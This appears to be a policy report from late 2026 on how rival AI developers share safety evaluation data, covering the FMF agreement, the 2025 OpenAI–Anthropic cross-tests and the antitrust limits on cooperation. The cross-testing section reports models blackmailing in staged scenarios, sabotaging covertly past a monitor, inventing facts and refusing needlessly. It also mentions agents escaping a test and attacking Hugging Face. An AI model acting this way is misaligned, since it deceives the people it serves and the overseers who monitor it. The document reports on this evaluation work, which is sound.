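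Everyday failures provide a better comparison. In the incidents of summer 2026, if one developer had warned the others early about how its agents got out of a test, they might have been able to check their own systems before anyone outside was affected. Developers that train similar models in similar ways are likely to run into the same problems, and each can save money by learning about them from someone else.

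Having a neutral party hold the data is probably the easiest condition to meet, though AI developers have not fully met it. The Frontier Model Forum gets its funding from the companies whose information it handles. A government institute would be more independent, but developers may fear that it will pass what it learns to regulators. An independent evaluator could hold the data if it did not depend on any one developer for income. Any holder would also have to protect material that could help someone build a weapon, which was a much smaller concern with most of eTOX's rat studies.

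Running shared software inside each company, as eTOX did, would solve only part of this. That arrangement kept a company's queries secret, but an AI developer that runs a shared test on its own computers can read the questions and train on them. If a test works only while its questions stay secret, the broker would have to run it, with access to the model, and return the results. Developers would then have to trust the broker with unreleased models as well as data. Lhasa earned the drug companies' trust by handling less sensitive information, such as data on manufacturing impurities, before they gave it their animal studies. An AI broker could start the same way, with human baselines and safeguard failures that have already been fixed.

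## What rival developers share with one another

AI developers have already shared some safety information with competitors, and both views of their incentives can be compared with this record. Six companies have a confidential agreement to share what they learn about dangers. In 2025 two of them tested each other's models, and they later discussed a binding contract to do so again. Several developers also release testing software for free. The record is short, though, and much of it comes from the companies' own accounts.

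### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Experts and lawyers from the FMF's six members spent a year working out the scope and legal protections of the agreement they signed in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share three categories of information, at first only with each other:

| Category | Examples | Evaluation data it could include |
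|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data, other ways past a model's safeguards | Safeguard failures |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate models, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Little or none |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or act autonomously | Capability scores and transcripts |

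On paper, members of the Frontier Model Forum can share evaluation results. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which a company may use the information it receives, all tied to safety or security. One is model evaluation, so a member can build a jailbreak shared by a rival into its own automated tests or into red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Others include strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse and preparing for incidents. A member can even generate artificial training data from what it learns, if the aim is to close a known safety gap.

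The limits on use address the worry that rivals will use safety information to improve their products. A member that learned an elicitation technique through the FMF could use it to test for dangerous knowledge but not to improve its coding assistant. That would be hard to enforce, because researchers cannot unlearn a technique and the company that shared it would struggle to prove where a rival's improvement came from. The limits also protect some items better than others, because jailbreaks are useful only to someone who runs them against a model, while news that a competitor's unreleased model can do something new is useful as soon as an executive hears it.

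The FMF says it has also built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it does not explain in its public accounts how these systems work.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on the agreement's first year, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members have successfully shared the information the agreement covers, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". The FMF also drew on the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker, and developed evaluation datasets to go with it. In May the FMF added that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

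None of the FMF's examples is a capability result. That may only reflect what the FMF chose to mention, but it fits developers' incentives. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can protect the recipient from an attack it was likely to face anyway. The warning also reveals little about how the sender trained its model, whereas a capability result reveals more and does less to protect the recipient.

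Outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange achieves, because the FMF has not published the agreement, the number of items exchanged or what each member contributed. Its account would be accurate whether members had shared hundreds of serious flaws that nobody else knew about or mostly material that was about to become public. For its earlier trial briefings, the FMF used published work, arranging for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic had written up and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

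It is also unclear what happens to a member that receives more information than it shares. The agreement is voluntary, and the FMF's descriptions of it mention no minimum contribution. The only companies the FMF is known to exclude are non-members, and other members might never notice if a company shared minor flaws and kept the serious ones to itself.

Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that sharing channels should focus on useful signals rather than volume. That is a fair reason not to judge the agreement by the number of items shared. The FMF could instead publish how many times shared information led a recipient to change a safeguard, which would reveal nothing about the flaws. Meserole (2026) also mentions in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the FMF has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. Paying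 outsiders to build tests lets members support shared work without handing over their own.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the FMF, which makes it an obvious candidate. The FMF also wants to distribute safety tools that are too dangerous to publish and set up channels with governments.

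Each new member of a sharing group brings information but also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking a particular jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and about 18% with ten. A developer willing to share a repaired flaw with the whole group might therefore want to share an unfixed one with fewer members.

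### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models are much better documented than anything the FMF has done. In June and early July, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. All six models were already on sale, and each company used the other's through a developer API. The companies relaxed some safety filters for each other and exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

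Anthropic looked mainly for harmful behaviour in long simulated conversations. Its auditing agent played the user and invented the setting, starting from 250 written prompts, and another copy of Claude scored the results. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic also used staged scenarios designed to get a model to blackmail someone, and SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. OpenAI's parallel report covers different areas: whether models put their operator's instructions above a user's, resist jailbreaks, invent facts, and scheme.

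| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | High scores in about 4% of o3's transcripts and under 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's |
| Anthropic | Blackmail, in a version adapted for these models | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Questions that tempt a model to invent facts | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
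| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret from the user | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |

Some of the findings were embarrassing. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with bombs, drugs and planned attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more. In the SHADE-Arena evaluation, the Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's.

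Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against treating the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. The software also lost the models' private reasoning between turns, which probably accounts for most of the difference in SHADE-Arena results. It did not support o3-pro's interface, so Anthropic could not include that model. OpenAI noted that it had replayed attacks its testers designed against its own models, so Claude might have weaknesses that the attacks missed. Both companies also pointed out that the scenarios were deliberately difficult or artificial and don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

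The exercise is good evidence that direct competitors will sometimes let each other publish bad news about their products. But it hurt them less than it might seem, because the faults were mostly in models they had begun to replace. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, and both companies said in their reports that their newer model did better on some of the problems. Neither company showed the other an unreleased model.

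Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models, so neither had to give the other its test items or elicitation methods. Each still learned how its models performed on a competitor's tests, and the published descriptions revealed something about how those tests worked. This arrangement suits developers that would find an outside check useful but consider their methods valuable.

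Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had benefited from testing each other's models. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tools, while OpenAI got outside confirmation of results it had seen internally. Yet Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. It did not cite secrecy as a reason. Presumably it did not find the exercise valuable enough to justify much more of this work.

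### The cross-testing pact of 2026

The two companies considered doing it again more formally. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, in which the South Korean broadcaster SBS relayed the details, lawyers for both sides were working to finalise the terms early in the year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese account of the same report, said that unreleased models were excluded.

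Nobody has established whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing agreement. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether they had concluded it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. Other accounts conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes negotiations still in progress in late September. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but this is an investment column that relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. In the original report's headline, the companies only "neared" a deal. It seems safest to treat the pact as a serious negotiation with no known result.

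Even if the companies had signed, the pact would have given each one access only to products that the other already sold. It would mainly have added permission to attack those products and an obligation that neither could drop on its own when the results became uncomfortable. Commercial interests help explain the promise to keep no data. As Ehsan points out, a tester who can send a model many questions collects answers that could help train a cheaper imitation. Deleting the data reduces that risk but makes the findings harder to check, because nobody could rescore the transcripts if a later study cast doubt on the original scoring.

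Ehsan argues that voluntary cross-testing is unlikely to last, because revealing where its model fails hurts a company immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. This free-rider problem would explain an abandoned deal, but the companies went ahead with cross-testing in 2025 under the same incentives, and their lawyers evidently worked on a contract in 2026. The problem may have made the pact less attractive without ruling it out.

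At a conference in September, Musk proposed that rival labs review each other's models before release. This would be more useful than testing products already on sale, because developers could fix faults before the public encountered them, but it would show competitors each developer's most commercially sensitive models. OpenAI's Sam Altman instead backed embedded evaluators, who have no competing model to improve. Reuters reported that the labs worry about losing secrets this way too.

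### Sharing to stop copying

Developers seem to have found it easier to cooperate against people who copy their models. In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without the owner's permission. All three had published warnings about the practice in February.

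A cheap imitation of one developer's model can take customers from its rivals as well, so each developer gains by helping its competitors stop the copying. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an imitation of a rival's model would cost a developer $30 million in sales, and that warning the rival would reduce the chance of a successful copy by ten percentage points. The warning would be worth $3 million to the developer that sent it, even if the rival never returned the favour. The sender would also give up little, because the warning could contain information about the copier, such as which accounts asked suspicious questions, without revealing anything about the sender's own model.

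A developer earns no direct revenue from warning rivals that a model can help someone make a pathogen. It gains only from a lower chance of a disaster that would damage the whole industry, and it may have to reveal what its own model can do.

Meserole gives a safety reason for fighting distillation. Training on a model's outputs copies its abilities but not its safeguards, so a stolen copy may help attackers whom the original would refuse. If the copier publishes the weights, anyone can use the model without restrictions. The danger is real and is one reason the FMF treats distillation as a security matter. But commercial and safety motives both favor sharing here, so the exchange is weak evidence of what developers would do for safety alone. It mostly shows that competition does not stop developers from sharing information when doing so protects their sales and the disclosure harms someone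 outside the group.

This also limits how far the FMF's membership can grow. Meserole describes foreign rivals that distil American models as a threat to US security. A Chinese developer with a dangerous flaw in its model might learn a lot from the FMF's jailbreak collections, but current members would be reluctant to admit a company they suspected of copying their models.

### Tests that developers give away

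Developers have been most open with testing software and some of their tests. Bowman and colleagues write that publishing evaluation materials may scale better than closely coordinated exercises, because other developers and outside evaluators can use the materials as they see fit. They list SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios among these materials. In October 2025 Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool that audits models through simulated conversations. Government institutes also contribute. Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute has offered Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations.

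The 2025 exercise shows why common software is useful. Anthropic's tests partly measured whether OpenAI's models could cope with an unfamiliar way of calling tools. The results would have been easier to interpret if OpenAI's own engineers had run the same tests with software that suited their models. OpenAI found the evaluations straightforward to run, but said that more standard software would make the next round easier and that the British and American government institutes were well placed to help with this.

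A company that publishes a test gives away the work that went into it, but may gain a good deal if others adopt it. Other people find errors in the test and report results on models that the company would otherwise have to test itself. Researchers it hires already know how to use its tools. The company also avoids adapting its systems to someone else's test. And it influences how others define safe behaviour, which could matter if a regulator or a large customer later asks for a result on that test.

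The exercise suggests that a developer's tests can at first be harder on its own models than on its competitors', because they are built to find its own models' faults. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude, and OpenAI's conflicting-instruction attacks came from attempts to break its own models. OpenAI thought this might explain why Claude did so well against those attacks. The developer may gain an advantage later, after it has spent months training its models to fix those faults and its competitors have not. Buyers would then have reason to be wary of a developer that leads on a test it wrote, especially if the test items are public.

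Members of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, pool their work on AILuminate, a benchmark that none of them owns. First released in December 2024, it measures how systems respond to harmful requests in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts hidden so that developers cannot train on them.

Pooling spreads the cost of writing the prompts, and a neutral organisation's results are more believable than a company's own. This is close to what the drug companies did with kidney markers. But AILuminate mostly tests how finished products respond to harmful requests. It does not require developers to share the specialised training and tools they use to find out how much a model without safeguards could help someone make weapons. The shared benchmark is therefore strong evidence that developers will pool test items for ordinary misuse, but weaker evidence that they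 would pool their methods for catastrophic risks.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some developers have another reason to want each other's results, because their safety rules depend on them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor's conduct meant that doing so would add little risk.

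To use such a clause properly, a developer needs to know whether its rival's model has reached the dangerous capability and how well the rival's safeguards work. An announcement that the model is "high risk" is not enough, because companies define their thresholds differently. The developer would want the rival's scores, the elicitation methods used to get them, and the failure rate of the rival's filters.

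A developer's incentive to tell a rival about its safeguards depends on how good they are. If it has a dangerous model with expensive, effective safeguards, it has an incentive to prove this, because the proof takes away the rival's excuse for cutting costs. If its safeguards are weak, it would rather say nothing. This resembles unravelling, in which firms with good products disclose their quality and customers take silence as a sign of poor quality, except that here the audience is competitors.

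Worse, the clauses can also give a developer that wants to cut costs a motive to believe that its rival is careless, and it may not look very hard for evidence to the contrary. Outsiders would have to trust its judgement unless the rival's results were public or a neutral body had confirmed them. Independent tests such as Gray Swan's help with released models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* notes that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. A developer could use those results to compare itself with a competitor without asking the competitor for anything, but not to compare models that only a company's own staff can use.

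So these policies create demand for evaluation data but much less supply. An agreement requiring each company to report in the same terms would help with both.

### The planned Standards Authority

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could lead to such an agreement. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. He wanted a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, labs would at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. A board with a majority of independent experts would oversee tests for cyber, biological and deception risks, and passing them could later become a legal condition for selling a model in the US. Hassabis expected companies to want to join because being tested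 would mark them as frontier labs, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

The Information, as relayed by 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reported that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry first. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had originally wanted federal oversight. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

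The working group has discussed four functions for the new body:

1. supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
2. setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. defining how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
4. accrediting independent auditors.

The group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already does some of it. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources and want to add further tests.

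If the authority did all this, developers' results would be easier to compare, which would help with the competitor clauses in their safety policies, but rivals would not necessarily share more with each other. Under FINRA's model, firms report to the organisation, not to their competitors. A developer might give the authority an unreleased model's biology results because no rival would see them. The other companies would benefit from knowing that someone had checked the model, but they would not learn how to improve their own tests unless the authority passed on general lessons.

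Much would depend on who runs it. People discussed for the role of scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Some of the possible leaders had not yet been approached. An authority that the three largest labs founded and funded would face the same doubts about independence as the FMF, and without government oversight it would be less able to resist its founders' wishes.

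The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. This has led to criticism that the founders could write rules that suit themselves and raise the cost of competing with them. The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models, and therefore which companies have to meet its standards. Someone who had worked with the FMF objected that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an institution, whether or not it solves the problem. This objection has some force because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the FMF, a body for sharing safety information, and could have published more about what it does before starting another.

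In September The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator claimed in October that it had already launched, but neither the companies nor a major news outlet has confirmed this. In early December the authority was still best regarded as a plan.

Other commitments are moving faster. On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord met officials and set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 a board committee should meet to review compliance. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will probably choose their auditors before the authority can accredit any.

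The groups also have different members. The Paris call for AI safety and security, a November declaration, commits ten AI companies to some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the FMF, the accord, the Paris call and the group planning the authority. A warning that a company has promised to give through one group may not reach a competitor that belongs only to another.

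### Which items move between rivals

The table puts the record together by item. It covers transfers between competing developers, including those they make by publishing to everyone.

| Item | What developers have shared | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring software and test scenarios | Several have published them | Strong: anyone can download them |
| Signs of attack or copying | Shared through private channels | Moderate: press reports and the FMF's account |
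| Jailbreaks and other safeguard flaws | Shared within the FMF | Moderate: the FMF gives no figures |
| Behaviour results for released models | OpenAI and Anthropic published results on each other in 2025 | Strong, but for one exercise |
| Transcripts | Excerpts from the same exercise | Strong, but only for excerpts |
| Capability results for unreleased models | The FMF agreement allows it; no public example | Weak |
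| Elicitation recipes with extra training | No public example | Weak |

Rival developers generally share information more readily when it is less commercially sensitive. They give away software that would earn them little and are not known to exchange recipes that could improve a competitor's product. This supports the view that they share what they lose least by sharing. Jailbreaks are the main exception. An unrepaired flaw is moderately sensitive, but developers seem willing to tell each other about it, probably because the same attack threatens all of them and the recipient can use the warning immediately.

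The lower rows are uncertain because the FMF's exchanges are confidential. Members may have repeatedly told each other about the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models without outsiders knowing. But the companies did not take more visible opportunities to show each other unreleased models. The 2025 exercise covered only models on sale, and the 2026 draft pact kept that limit even though the two sides could have written whatever secrecy terms they wanted. A company that would not show a competitor an unreleased model under a binding contract is unlikely to be sharing detailed results on that model through a voluntary arrangement.

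## Whether antitrust law deters sharing

OpenAI and Anthropic kept unreleased models out of both their 2025 exercise and their 2026 draft pact. They may have been protecting their secrets, or following legal advice, because US competition law limits what rivals can agree on. Developers have suggested for years that this law holds them back from working together on safety. If the law is the main obstacle, Congress or the enforcement agencies could remove that obstacle without changing how the companies compete.

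### What rivals may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a developer that decides alone to publish a test or delay a model.

A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se too. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They usually judge joint research this way because it can lead to cheaper or better products.

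Courts may not count safety as a benefit in antitrust cases. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, legal researcher Felstead (2026) cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, but companies can't rely on that leniency.

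Courts generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, because an exchange is not in itself an agreement to compete less. How they judge one depends largely on what a rival could do with the information. Suppose two developers are racing to release a coding model, and one tells the other that its model won't be ready before March. The other can take its time, or keep its price up until then, without fear of being overtaken. News that the unreleased model is weak at coding would have much the same effect. But knowing how a competitor scores its virology test doesn't help anyone decide when to launch or what to charge. An agreed release threshold is legally riskier than any exchange of information, because it directly limits what the companies sell.

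Exchanges between competitors carry the most antitrust risk when they involve information that companies would normally hide from each other anyway. When a developer keeps unreleased results from a rival, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it is following legal advice or protecting its lead.

### A scoring tool, pooled results and a release rule

If three developers jointly write software that grades answers to virology questions, they save money, their results become easier to compare, and each can still release whatever it likes. Such a collaboration carries very little legal risk. The risk would grow if they agreed to use no other tool, or if they dominated the market and denied the tool to a smaller competitor that needed it. A club that shares only with contributors can solve the free-rider problem, but its members have to be careful about whom they exclude. Publishing the tool avoids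 that difficulty.

Suppose the same developers pool their virology scores for models they have not released. Each could find out whether it had run the test badly, but would also learn who was ahead and perhaps when the next models were coming. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, so the result would depend on the details. A neutral third party could return only the average, but that would hide little with so few companies. If the scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.73, and the developer that scored 0.9 can work out that the other two average 0.65. It would be safer to send the results only to safety staff, after a delay and without launch dates.

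An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, could also reduce the risk. As Felstead (2026) describes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, it guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. As an invented example, suppose pooling results would be worth $5 million to a developer, which sees a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over a $100 million loss to customers. Triple damages make the expected cost $6 million, so the developer stays out. Limiting damages to the actual loss lowers the expected cost to $2 million, so the developer joins if its legal fees and competitive losses total less than $3 million.

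In the riskiest case, the three developers agree not to release any model that scores above 0.80 on the test. This is an agreement to limit output, and a court could find it illegal without considering whether it made a pandemic less likely. The joint-research law would not help the developers, because it excludes agreements that restrict output.

Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that resembles this rule. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, but large if the companies sign a contract with each other. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to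 defend than a contract among the companies, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. A plaintiff would use the commitments, checks and penalties that make the scheme work to prove that an agreement existed.

This problem can affect simple warnings too. If developers exchange alarming test results and then all delay their models, customers could allege an unspoken agreement, even if each company decided on its own.

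### The missing guidelines

In December 2024, the two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their guidelines on collaborations between competitors. Under the 2000 version, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of any affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Frontier developers probably lost less from the withdrawal than other companies, since the largest of them together would exceed 20% of almost any market they compete in. But they lost an official explanation of how the agencies would weigh a collaboration's benefits against its harms.

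In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement, but they did not indicate whether or when they would issue one, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that legal uncertainty does most of its damage by preventing collaborations. Its AI example was the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, which it took from Felstead's March article. That article says only that antitrust fears were "potentially" why the companies tested released models. The Center's example therefore adds no independent evidence for Felstead's conjecture, which neither company has confirmed.

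The new guidance doesn't seem to have been published. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) found no guidance on AI security as of early August. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November.

Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan before they carry it out. These reviews often take months, which is too slow for sharing a newly discovered jailbreak but would be acceptable for a joint testing programme planned a year ahead.

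### Whether developers need a waiver

In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government to help companies discuss a slowdown. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company could start work without first getting an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

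These positions are compatible. A developer can strengthen its safeguards or bring in embedded evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor, so it doesn't need a waiver to start. Altman did not claim that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The newsletter aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, explains that this could work because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned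 the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions.

Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, but the danger he describes is real if the largest developers agree on when models can be released. The accusation makes much less sense when developers warn each other about a jailbreak, because such a warning doesn't raise prices or keep a competitor out of the market.

The Chamber of Commerce asked its experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Hardly any wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law would be adequate if the agencies explained how they would apply it. One expert noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If guidance is enough for agreed delays, as these experts believe, developers shouldn't need a new law to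 share test methods, which is an easier legal question.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, nevertheless introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to create an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about certain AI risks and help each other with software, data or staff. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, if they first gave the Department of Justice written notice.

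The bill covers AI that substantially helps someone make chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, or escapes human control. It also covers theft or copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. All three virology examples could qualify. Tests for invented facts or needless refusals, which OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, probably would not.

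The protection comes with conditions:

- The companies must act in good faith and only to reduce these risks, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose.
- A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
- An exchange of information cannot include prices or costs, or serve as cover for fixing prices or dividing up a market.
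- If someone sues, the company has to prove that it met the good-faith and purpose tests.
- The Department of Justice can still ask a court to stop a collaboration that is likely to increase the risks overall.

A company that shared would therefore still have to defend itself in court. Sharing a jailbreak would be fairly easy to defend because it has little commercial use. An unreleased model's scores would be harder, because a plaintiff could argue that executives also used them to plan products. The bill would help least with the evaluation data developers are already most reluctant to share.

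Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors gave the sponsors input on it. They argue that agency guidance would not be enough, because customers and state governments could still sue.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but judging by the headline, it may not have survived later negotiations. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Schiff would be in the majority if he reintroduced the bill.

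### The cyber-threat law of 2015

Schiff and Banks modelled their bill on an exemption for computer security. In 2014 the antitrust agencies found that some companies would not share information about cyber threats with competitors because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but many companies were still unsure. Twenty months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives an antitrust exemption to exchanges made for cybersecurity purposes.

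Just Security concedes that the 2015 law may have changed little about what was legal, but says it gave companies far more certainty. The episode is good evidence that lawyers can discourage sharing that the law allows. It does not show how much more companies shared afterwards.

AI developers might be able to use this law for some exchanges. Felstead sees some merit in that argument, but according to Just Security, the law does not cover current AI risks. A jailbreak looks fairly similar to an ordinary software flaw, unlike a virology score.

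The exemption may also have expired. Congress originally set the law to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it temporarily. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes a June draft that would renew it, but it is uncertain whether the protections were still in force in December 2026. A company planning to exchange information for several years cannot rely much on a law that may lapse.

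### The lawsuit, the White House accord and Europe

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies largely on the other companies' leaders publicly supporting Amodei the day his essay appeared, and on a July statement signed by senior staff at several labs. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

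Publicly praising a competitor's idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and the lawsuit does not challenge the sharing of test results. Still, the suit will probably make company lawyers more cautious, because it shows how quickly customers can sue even when no agency has acted.

The voluntary accord that several developers signed at the White House in September barely changes the legal risk. Felstead explains that companies obeying a binding law are not conspiring, but the accord is not a law. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that informal approval from government officials does not make an illegal agreement legal. The accord may make the Department of Justice less likely to object to what the companies do under it, but customers and states could still sue. It also creates little new risk, because it mainly calls for each company to set up its own controls and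 hire its own auditor.

European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows some that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover information exchange, so companies have more official guidance there than in the US. European regulators are unlikely to have much sympathy for an agreed slowdown, though. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top enforcer thinks competition protects against the dangers of AI. In the same report, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. A US waiver would not protect companies in Europe, so developers that sell in both places would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

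### How much non-sharing antitrust explains

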